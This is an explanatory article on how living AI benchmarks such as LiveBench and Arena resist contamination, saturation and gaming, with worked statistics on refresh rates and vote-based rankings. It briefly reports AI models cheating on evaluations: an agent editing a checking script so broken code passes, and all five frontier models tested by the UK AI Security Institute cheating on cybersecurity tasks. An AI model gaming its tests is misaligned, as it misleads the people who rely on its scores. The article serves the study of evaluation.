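# How continually run public evaluations shape AI developers' incentives and resist gaming

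## What a continually run public evaluation is and why fixed tests wear out

A continually run public evaluation is a test of AI models whose organisers keep gathering new test material, running models on it and publishing the results. Researchers also call it a living benchmark. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A high place on a ranking like Arena's brings a developer attention, customers and money, so the ranking influences what developers build as well as measuring it.

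### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed procedure for testing AI models, made up of tasks and a scoring rule. Five hundred school arithmetic problems, with one point for each correct final answer, would be a benchmark. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, such as a web page that ranks forty models by the share of those problems they solved.

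Most of the models discussed here are language models, which developers build in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The second, *post-training*, shapes how the model answers and acts. For instance, a developer might pay people to choose the better of two answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose.

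*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If one of the arithmetic problems is posted with its solution on a homework forum, and the developer's training data includes that forum, the model may recall the answer without working it out, though nobody intended that. *Gaming* is raising a score in ways that don't improve the quality it is meant to measure. A programming agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) games its test if it edits the checking script so that a broken program passes. *Saturation* occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. If the five best models solve between 488 and 493 of the 500 problems, their order is mostly chance.

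### From shared tasks to moving tests

Benchmarks began as a way for buyers to choose a computer by running the same program on several machines (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*). The form used in AI research dates from the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, promoted the Common Task Framework. Under this framework, organisers set a concrete problem, release data for building systems, and score every entry on data the entrants have not seen. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) dates DARPA's adoption of the framework to 1986, for machine translation, while *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) places it in the late 1980s and describes a turn away from grand claims about general intelligence.

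Frequent benchmark scoring also changed how researchers worked, decades before anyone sold a chatbot. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) repeats the language researcher Kenneth Church's observation that this scoring allowed "hill climbing", where a team makes a change, sees at once whether the score rises, and keeps the change if it does.

Language researchers call competitions of this kind shared tasks. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) describes a field in which some shared tasks issue a call every year while new ones keep appearing. Machine learning researchers instead began to reuse the same datasets as standing benchmarks after a graduate student, David Aha, set up the UCI repository, from which anyone could download datasets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits this practice with transforming the field. A downloadable test takes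 almost no effort to run again, but every competitor then has the answers and can keep optimizing for the same test for years.

By the late 2010s, fixed tests were wearing out quickly. The creators of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks from 2018, thought it was beyond the methods of the day, but models saturated it within a year. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) cites that episode and introduces a platform of the same name for tests that change as models improve. On the platform, a person writes an example meant to fool a current model, and other people check that it is fair. The organisers use the collected examples to test models and to train stronger ones, which become the targets of the next round.

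An earlier dataset built this way, Adversarial NLI, tests whether models can tell if a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Models with more than 90% accuracy on older fixed datasets for the same task could not exceed 50% on its second and third rounds. Part of that drop comes from the method, since people had picked the items because a model got them wrong, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often models fail on ordinary text. New items also became harder to produce, and in the later rounds paid crowd workers found a verified model error in fewer than one attempt in ten. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) then opened the platform to anyone who could write a short configuration file. Arena, which launched in April 2023, kept the live models and public contributions but replaced the agreed right answer with voters' preferences.

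### How worn the current tests are

A recent count of worn-out tests comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text benchmarks. For each they took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided it by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

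Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 0 when the top models' scores clearly differ and close to 1 when chance could explain the differences. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The saturation index depends heavily on m. In the textbook formula, m would be the number of test items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 88%. With m = 100, the index is about 0.82, so the test counts as highly saturated, but with m = 10,000 it is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried m = n on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only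 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation classes. The ranking is therefore a firmer finding than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated, which depends more on the choice of m.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant in a sample of 60 benchmarks. But when Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. The other was the number of items, partly because that number appears in the formula for the saturation index.

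They also distinguish saturation from what they call stagnation, in which the top models are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the best attainable score. They point out that saturation can be good news. If a test is sound and every leading model passes it, the models can probably do the task. But models that have only become good at the test can get the same near-perfect scores.

### Goodhart's law

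This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he helped to establish that the amount of money people held had a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue that interest rates alone should keep money growth in check, and it lifted its direct limits on lending in 1971. Within two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the relation predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) blames much of this on the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, kept its earlier relation to incomes and interest rates. Goodhart noticed that in other countries too, the relation that broke down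 worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

Goodhart made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audits of British universities. It is catchier and makes a stronger claim, because it drops the "tend to".

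Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and all of them have counterparts in AI testing.

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest score also picks the luckiest error. Their model is M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal.
- Extremal: a relation that held among ordinary cases fails among extreme ones. A quiz may track usefulness among weak models and lose the connection among strong ones.
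- Causal: someone acts on a factor that moves the measure without moving the goal to match. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill may raise marks on two different tests, and marks on one then predict marks on the other less well.
- Adversarial: another party, with aims of its own, works on the measure because it knows that somebody relies on it.

The regressional case can occur even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose models' true ability averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. Ability then accounts for 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 80 has an expected ability of 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 78. The other two points are, on average, luck, so lucky models tend to rank higher on a leaderboard sorted by score.

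A measure that overstates the winner's score by two points is still useful. Whether the problem gets worse than that depends on how the error is distributed, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With normally distributed error, they find only a weak form of the law. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal. The measure and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top values, so a higher score there is a sign of a worse model. This would happen on a leaderboard if a few developers had found tricks that added more points than any real improvement.

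### Two ways a score can rise

When a developer announces that its new model scores ten points higher than the last one, the model may have improved at the ability the test is meant to measure or only at the test itself. Most real gains are probably a mix of the two. The announcement alone doesn't show how much of each, because both kinds of improvement raise the score.

A second test with new items of the same kind helps distinguish real improvement from memorised answers, because only real improvement should carry over. Koyejo describes the classic case in *Compass and certificate*. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. Gaming cannot explain the whole drop,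 since the new photographs were also harder. The stable ranking is more telling, because a model that had risen merely by fitting the old photographs should have lost its place.

Koyejo uses this result to distinguish between a benchmark as a compass, which shows which of two models is better, and as a certificate, which shows that a model is good enough to use. ImageNet worked as a compass. Koyejo also warns against applying the result to contaminated tests, or when some developers train for the test much more than others do, because either can change how the models rank.

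### The forms in use in 2026

A continually run evaluation is meant to make that second test permanent. The simplest way is to keep refreshing the questions. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions, retires old ones and marks answers against known solutions. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that most popular benchmarks never change after publication, although LiveCodeBench, a programming test that does change, was among the few that many developers cited in 2025.

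Public voting sites such as Arena get new questions from their visitors, whose votes replace an answer key. Organisers of a held-out test set keep the questions from developers and report only scores. Akhtar and colleagues found no less saturation among private tests than among public ones, but they had only four private tests, too few to show much either way.

Safety trackers apply the same routine to harmful behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The benchmarks measure, among other things, how often attackers can extract help with chemical weapons and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, so a lower score is better. Gray Swan also borrows from the other forms of evaluation by keeping its test items private and drawing its attacks from public competitions.

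### The cycle and where distortion enters

All of these evaluations go round the same five steps.

1. Material comes in. Organisers write questions, take them from recent publications or accept them from the public. Some items will have wrong answers, and the people who volunteer questions may want different things from a model than most users do. Material that has already been on the web for a while may be contaminated before its first use.

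2. Models are scored. Here random error enters, along with any bias of the voters or the grading program, such as a preference for longer answers. A model can also cheat. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five did it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

3. Results are published. A developer who has tried several private variants (unreleased versions under anonymous labels) and publishes only the best result is also publishing that version's luck. Developers choose which tests to advertise, too. In 139 model releases from 2025, Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks, and 63.2% of them appeared in the announcements of one developer only, which leaves little to compare.

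4. Developers respond. They look at where their model lost and change its training. This is the reason to run a public evaluation at all, since the response may be a better model. It is also the point at which a developer can train on the test items or on imitations of them, and at which effort moves towards whatever the scoring rule happens to reward.

5. Material is replaced. If organisers wait too long, contamination and saturation build up. If they replace items often, a model tested in March and a model tested in September have sat different exams, and the organisers have to run the older model again before anyone can compare the two.

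## Collecting fresh questions and retiring old ones

LiveBench's refreshes are the easiest to follow because its organisers explain where the questions come from, how they mark the answers and when they replace the questions. Researchers at Abacus.AI, New York University and several other institutions launched it in June 2024. The paper *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 tasks in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. A model's overall score is the plain average of its six category scores.

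### One refresh, step by step

The organisers first look for material newer than the models' training data. They use recent school mathematics competitions, abstracts of new scientific papers, articles from *The Guardian*, plot summaries of new films and tables newly uploaded to public data sites. They usually alter the material before using it, for example by rewording a competition problem and reordering its answer options, or by planting spelling mistakes in an abstract for the model to correct. A few tasks need no outside material, because a program can generate new logic puzzles on demand.

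The organisers then choose questions of suitable difficulty. Each task has 40 to 100 questions, and they loosely aim for the top models to answer between 30% and 70% correctly. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, costs money to run and doesn't help to rank them.

Every question also needs an answer key, and LiveBench accepts only questions with an objectively correct answer. The alterations often supply the key: the original abstract is the key to the spelling task, and the original summary is the key to a task in which the model puts shuffled sentences back in order. A program can then do all the marking, which avoids the biases of human voters and of models used as judges. But requiring objective answers means LiveBench has to leave out a lot of what people ask models to do. White and colleagues give the example of writing a travel guide to Hawaii. When a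 task does involve writing a story, the program checks only whether the model obeyed instructions such as a word limit, so a dull story can get full marks.

New questions count towards the scores at once, but the organisers wait a month before publishing them. They mainly retire the oldest tasks and those easiest for current models. They say they plan to replace a sixth of the questions each month on average, so that the whole test turns over in about six months. To keep the cost down, they limit the leaderboard to 40 to 50 models and run each on about 200 questions a month.

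The early updates were smaller than planned. In the first, the organisers added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000. In the second, they replaced 132 questions, about 13%, all in mathematics, and left the other five categories unchanged. The conference version of White and colleagues' paper, dated April 2025, lists only these two updates. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* lists a further release on 25 April 2025. AIgazine's *Claude 4.5 Opus tops LiveBench rankings with 76.20 Global Score* reports that the organisers overhauled the whole method over a later holiday period, apparently at the end of 2025. LiveBench was therefore still active, but these dates don't establish that it was updated monthly.

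White and colleagues report that model rankings barely changed from one version to the next, with a rank correlation above 0.997 each time. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because 868 of the 1,000 questions were unchanged at the second update, so the rankings before and after it were based mostly on the same answers.

### How much a model may already have seen

If LiveBench keeps to its plan and always retires the oldest sixth of its questions, the test on any given day will consist of six equal batches, added one month apart and ranging from zero to five months old. A model whose training data ends three months before the test day could have seen the three oldest batches, which make up half the test.

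Delaying publication by one month reduces the share of the test that could have been in the model's training data. A batch that joined the test three months ago became public only two months ago, after the training data ended. Only the batches from four and five months ago, a third of the test, could have been included.

The share of older questions also depends on how the organisers choose which ones to retire. If they retired a random sixth each month, (5/6)³, or about 58%, of the questions would be at least three months old, and about a third of the original questions would remain after six months. Since the organisers consider both age and easiness, the real share of questions at least three months old is probably between 50% and 58%, before allowing for the delay.

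How much contamination raises a model's score depends on how much better the model does on questions it has seen. If it answers 60% of unfamiliar questions and 80% of familiar ones correctly, it scores 70% on a test where half the questions are familiar and about 67% where a third are. A refresh that replaces only some of the familiar questions therefore reduces the benefit of contamination but doesn't remove it.

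The calculation also assumes that a new question contains new material, which isn't always true. LiveBench's competition problems can come from contests up to 11 months old, so a model may have been trained on the original problem and its published solution long before the reworded version was added to the test. Rewording makes it harder to recall the answer word for word, but the same method still solves the problem. Freshly generated puzzles avoid this, although a developer can generate thousands of similar ones to train on.

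### Other ways to get fresh material

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest sites and dates each one, so a tester can select only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. One reason to do this is evidence, cited by White and colleagues, that models' success on Codeforces, one of these sites, drops sharply on problems published after that date.

But dates only help if new problems keep coming. On 10 July 2026, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench contained 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. A model with training data from the second half of 2025 would have no clean problems left in that release. Models with different cut-off dates are also tested on different problems if each is given only those newer than its training data. The test covers only algorithmic problems that fit in a single file, according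 to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench*. Professional programmers spend much of their time on large codebases that other people wrote.

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench test models on recent bug reports from public software projects. For each report, an automated system recreates the project as it was before a programmer fixed the bug, and the model has to write its own fix. The fix succeeds if the project's tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that already passed still do. These tests can't show whether another programmer would find the new code readable or want to maintain it. The method also favours projects with good tests, because it relies on them to grade the fix. The material is never entirely unseen, since a bug becomes usable only after someone has published the fix.

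One way round this is to use code that was never public. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in five programming languages that takes its examples from private code. Outsiders then have to trust the organisers' description of the problems.

ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. A model might have to give the probability that a share price will be higher in a month, or that a government will fall before the end of the year. The usual penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The organisers have to wait for the results, and the model may be out of date by the time long-range questions resolve. A single surprise, such as a market crash,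 can decide dozens of questions, so a thousand forecasts may contain far less independent evidence than a thousand mathematics problems. On questions from a prediction market, a model with web access can do well by copying the market price.

Newly published text can serve as a test. The tester feeds a model this morning's news articles and records the probability it gave to each next piece of text. The model's score is the average of −log₂ p, where lower is better. A piece scores one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and three bits if the probability was one in eight. This test needs no question writer or answer key, and there is new text every day. However, it measures the skill that models learn in the first stage of training, and post-training can make a model a better assistant but a worse predictor of news articles. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which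 many companies don't provide for their best models.

All these methods use whatever material becomes available. An organiser who wants to know where models are weak can instead look for their mistakes.

### Collecting what models get wrong

Dynabench collected fresh questions by asking people to write examples that fooled a current model. Humanity's Last Exam applied the idea to expert knowledge. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI invited specialists everywhere to submit questions that would stump the best models. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

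The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. The first scores were therefore very low. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). As with Adversarial NLI, the filter makes those first scores a poor guide to what the models knew. Later models' scores are more informative because the filter did not use those models. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results in which the best model had reached 46% by May 2026. The organisers have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they regularly correct and extend.

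*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, wrote 321 starting questions and kept each one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

This filter is much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models each attempt a question four times, which gives 20 chances for a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Many questions can therefore pass the filter even though models nearly always answer them correctly.

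Kelly and colleagues then wrote four variants of each question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture. They discarded six questions because they couldn't find enough variants that also caused a failure, which left 315 families of five. They dropped 64 families because fewer than three of four people had solved the starting question, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. Finally, they removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

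On a single try the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated on arrival. Kelly and colleagues' main score is far stricter. It is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in a row. They estimate it from six attempts per question. If c of the six are correct, the probability that four attempts drawn from them are all correct is

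C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. Multiplying this number across the four questions gives the family's score. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family gets C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so a single slip cuts the score from 1 to one third.

On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, and the gaps between them widened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score. Changing the scoring rule separated the models as a harder set of questions would have. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. It therefore got 16 in a row 92.4% of the time, while a model with 97.8% accuracy that made its errors at random would do so only about 70% of the time.

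On the starting questions in the final test, a single human attempt was right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on the full set. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure people's consistency across repeated attempts and variants, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. People and models struggled with different things. Models were very good at logic and arithmetic but made most of their errors in reading pictures, where people did best.

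These scores are more useful for showing developers which weaknesses to work on than for estimating how often failures occur in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues want tests like theirs to keep changing as expectations rise, perhaps with questions from the public. Such updates would bring back the Dynabench cycle of finding errors and training on them.

### Why the search for failures can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, works out the conditions under which this cycle keeps producing better models for as long as people keep finding mistakes.

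In the model, D is the collection of all the cases that matter, and each case has a correct label. Developers first train a classifier, h₀, on ordinary data. Annotators find the cases in D that h₀ gets wrong, and the organisers mix those with the original data. Developers train h₁ on the mixture, annotators find its errors, and so on. At the end, all the classifiers decide each case by majority vote. Developers can get the error rate on any mixture they receive down to ε but no lower. Annotators can, unrealistically, find every kind of mistake.

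If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough to eliminate all errors. Each new classifier would correctly label every example that earlier ones got wrong, so no two classifiers would share a mistake and a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

With a realistic ε, three rounds still help a lot. Suppose that the original data represent D well and that every part of a mixture has equal weight. Half of the second mixture then consists of h₀'s errors. Since h₁ is wrong on at most ε of the whole mixture, it is wrong on at most 2ε of that half. The errors of h₀ make up at most ε of D, so both classifiers are wrong on at most 2ε² of D. The same reasoning gives bounds of 3ε² for h₀ and h₂ and 6ε² for h₁ and h₂. The majority is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.11%, compared with 1% after a single round of training.

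More rounds do not guarantee further improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are cases in which the final error is still at least ε²/8. This is because each round adds another set of errors to the mixture, so each set gets a smaller share. If the mixture has 20 equal parts, each part is 5% of it, and a classifier with a target error of ε = 5% could get one part completely wrong and still meet the target. It can therefore lose what it learned in an early round while training on a later one.

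This is a worst case, and many real cycles might do better. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process on a set of small photographs and a set of sentence pairs. They first removed every example that a reference model got wrong, so that perfect accuracy was possible. The error still levelled off above zero. On the photographs, a run's early performance, good or bad, persisted through later rounds.

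Wrong or arbitrary labels make things worse. Suppose 4% of cases have labels no better than a coin toss. Any model will be marked wrong on about half of these, which is 2% of all cases. If it also errs on 2% of the clean cases, the bad labels account for 51% of its apparent errors. If it improves to 0.5% on clean cases, they account for 81%. As models improve, more of the errors that annotators find are faults in the test. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of randomly labelled cases is larger than ε, these cases can come to fill a substantial part of the training mixture, and models trained on it may get worse at ordinary cases.

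Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 families that had passed the check by human solvers and threw out 46% for faults in the questions, answers or marking. This suggests that anyone who collects questions that models fail, without a similar audit, could end up with a test made largely of faulty items. The audit seems to have worked, since a second model reviewed the remaining wrong answers and flagged only 3% as possibly defensible.

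Shirali and colleagues also found a design that does better than a simple chain of rounds. Organisers run three rounds, combine the three classifiers into one, collect its errors and repeat the procedure twice more. This takes nine rounds of training and reduces the guaranteed error to the order of ε³. They doubt that much more than this is practical.

None of this limits a test like LiveBench in the same way, because the theorem concerns models trained on collected errors. LiveBench's organisers replace questions to keep the measurement clean, but they have a different problem because each replacement changes the test.

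### Comparing scores across versions

In White and colleagues' paper, OpenAI's o1-preview had the top LiveBench score, 64.7. After the later overhaul, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus led with 76.2. Models improved in between, but the 11.5-point difference doesn't measure by how much, because the questions and the method also changed. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, so scores can be compared directly within a release. Retiring the easiest questions also lowers scores. Among models that took every version up to the second update, the average score fell by about 1.2%, although the models hadn't changed.

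An invented example shows how organisers can correct for this. An older model scores 73% on a test in March. By September the organisers have replaced half the questions with harder ones, and a newer model scores 72%. The full results show that the newer model is better, even though its overall score is slightly lower.

| Model | Questions kept from March | New questions | March test | September test |
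|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 73% | 50% | 73% | 62% if rerun |
| Newer | 82% | 62% | not run | 72% |

The most direct remedy is to run the older model again in September. It gets 62%, so the newer model is really ten points ahead. LiveBench can do this for the models it keeps on its leaderboard. Evaluators can also run a new model on an old version of the test, since Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a ready-to-run copy, lets users choose a release by date. But companies withdraw models. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions, but had to leave it out of their tests because Google had by then begun sending requests for it to a newer model.

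If the older model is no longer available, organisers can compare the two models on the questions that both versions of the test share. In the example, the newer model scores 82% on these and the older one 73%, a lead of nine points. The comparison needs many shared questions, because even with 200 the standard error of the difference is about four points if the two models' errors are independent. The shared questions are also the oldest in the test, so they are the most likely to be in the newer model's training data. If the newer model had seen some of them and scored 90% on the whole shared set as a result, its lead would appear to be 17 points. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping the shared questions secret, but then they can't use them as public examples.

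Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses all the answers together. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The numbers in the table come from this formula, with a = 1 for every question, b = 0 for the kept questions and b = 1 for the new ones. The older model has θ = 1 and the newer one θ = 1.5. An organiser who fits the formula to the March and September answers can recover the 0.5 difference in θ without running the older model again.

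The method still needs the versions to share some questions or models. Only the difference θ − b affects the answers, so a model of ability 1.5 on questions of difficulty 1 gets the same 62% as a model of ability 0.5 on questions of difficulty 0. Without any overlap, there is no way to tell a strong model on a hard test from a weak one on an easy test. The formula also treats ability as a single number. On LiveBench, instruction-following scores were more weakly related to the other categories than mathematics, coding and reasoning scores were to each other. A refresh that changes the balance of tasks can therefore favour one model over another in a way that a single θ doesn't capture.

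Kelly and colleagues fitted an item response theory model to 84,864 answers and used it to choose 28 of their 136 families for publication, keeping the rest private. The ranking of models on the public part had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on the whole test. This is encouraging for using a small set of questions to link two versions of a test, although the correlation is somewhat inflated because the whole test includes the public part.

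A change in the scoring rule can make old and new results incomparable even if every question stays the same. ARC-AGI includes puzzle games that score models against human players. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), in April 2026 the organisers replaced the second-best human with the median human as the standard for each level, and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15 times that standard. Older results need to be recalculated before they can be compared with newer ones.

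A lead can be fragile even after a correct adjustment. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten multi-task benchmarks and checked whether the leader's advantage was more than negligible, whether it won on most tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if a few tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these checks. Oh calls a lead fragile if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse it, and LiveBench plans to replace a similar share of its questions, a sixth, every month. An ordinary refresh would overturn fewer leads than Oh's check, which removes the tasks that favour the leader most. Still, when two models swap places after an update, the new mix of questions may fully explain the change.

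## Turning public votes into a ranking

Because Arena has no answer key, it relies entirely on a long list of votes, each giving one person's opinion of one pair of answers. A statistical model turns these votes into a score for every AI model.

### From a prompt to a vote

In each battle, a visitor types any prompt, and Arena sends it to two models, whose answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the visitor cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Arena also filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer.

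In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that their site asks voters for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the text leaderboard now has more than five million votes.

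A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If people cast those votes while the model was still an unreleased private variant, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

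P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

where A and B are the two models' scores. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, use this form of the equation. Arena originally used Elo ratings, the system from chess, which change after every game. It switched to fitting all the votes at once because this gives better estimates.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two AI models, the gap between their scores can be calculated directly. If A wins 640 of 1,000 battles, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. With more models, the scores must fit the results for all pairs at once. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A is 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time even if the two have never met.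 Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 50 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions the same. Arena therefore needs a fixed reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) studied a version that always gave Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, a score of 1,114. A score of 1,527 therefore shows how a model compares with the others, not how good it is in absolute terms. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards for AI answers have been rising, but if voters became stricter with all models equally, the gaps could stay the same.

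### What a seven-point lead means

In Arena's table from late November 2026, the leader had 1527 points and a close rival had 1520. Putting the seven-point gap into the formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) ≈ 0.51

A model with a seven-point lead would win about 51 out of 100 battles against the runner-up, so a headline about a company taking first place by that margin describes a difference that a user could hardly notice. With a 100-point lead, the stronger model would win about 64% of the time, which still leaves the weaker model winning more than a third of the battles.

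The gap is also uncertain. If two nearly equal models meet n times, the standard error of the gap between them is about 347/√n points. After 1,000 battles, that is 11 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±22. Distinguishing a seven-point gap from zero would take about 9,500 direct battles. The real calculation also uses both models' battles against everyone else. Chiang and colleagues estimate the standard errors with the "sandwich" method, which still works in large samples when the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately right.

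Arena publishes a rank spread next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Suppose the scores of 1527 and 1520 each have an interval of ±5 points. The leader could be as low as 1522 and the other model as high as 1525, so the rank spreads overlap and Arena regards the two as tied. If the intervals were equally wide, each would have to be narrower than ±3.5 points for a seven-point lead to separate the models.

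### Which models meet, and how often

These intervals account for chance in the votes, but not for bias in who votes, what people ask or which models are paired. Arena's visitors choose to take part, and no formula can recover the opinions of people who never visit.

Arena controls which models are paired. Chiang and colleagues favoured the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. Under the current policy, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed more frequent battles for new and leading models as one example. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% are between two public models.

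To stop the pairings from distorting the scores, Arena weights each vote by one divided by the probability of showing that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 1-in-10 chance of appearing counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 1-in-2 chance.

In an invented example, models A and B each win half their battles against each other, but A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time. No set of three scores can reproduce all of these results. If every pair meets equally often, the best fit puts A 49 points above B. If A and B meet eight times as often as either meets C, the lead shrinks to 8 points, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. Reweighting the battles so that each pair counts equally restores the 49-point lead.

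Arena says this keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. That is true in the sense that the scores approach those that equal pairing would give. But A's 49-point lead over B implies that A wins 57% of their matchups, although each wins half the time. The error comes from assuming that one number can describe a model's strength against every opponent.

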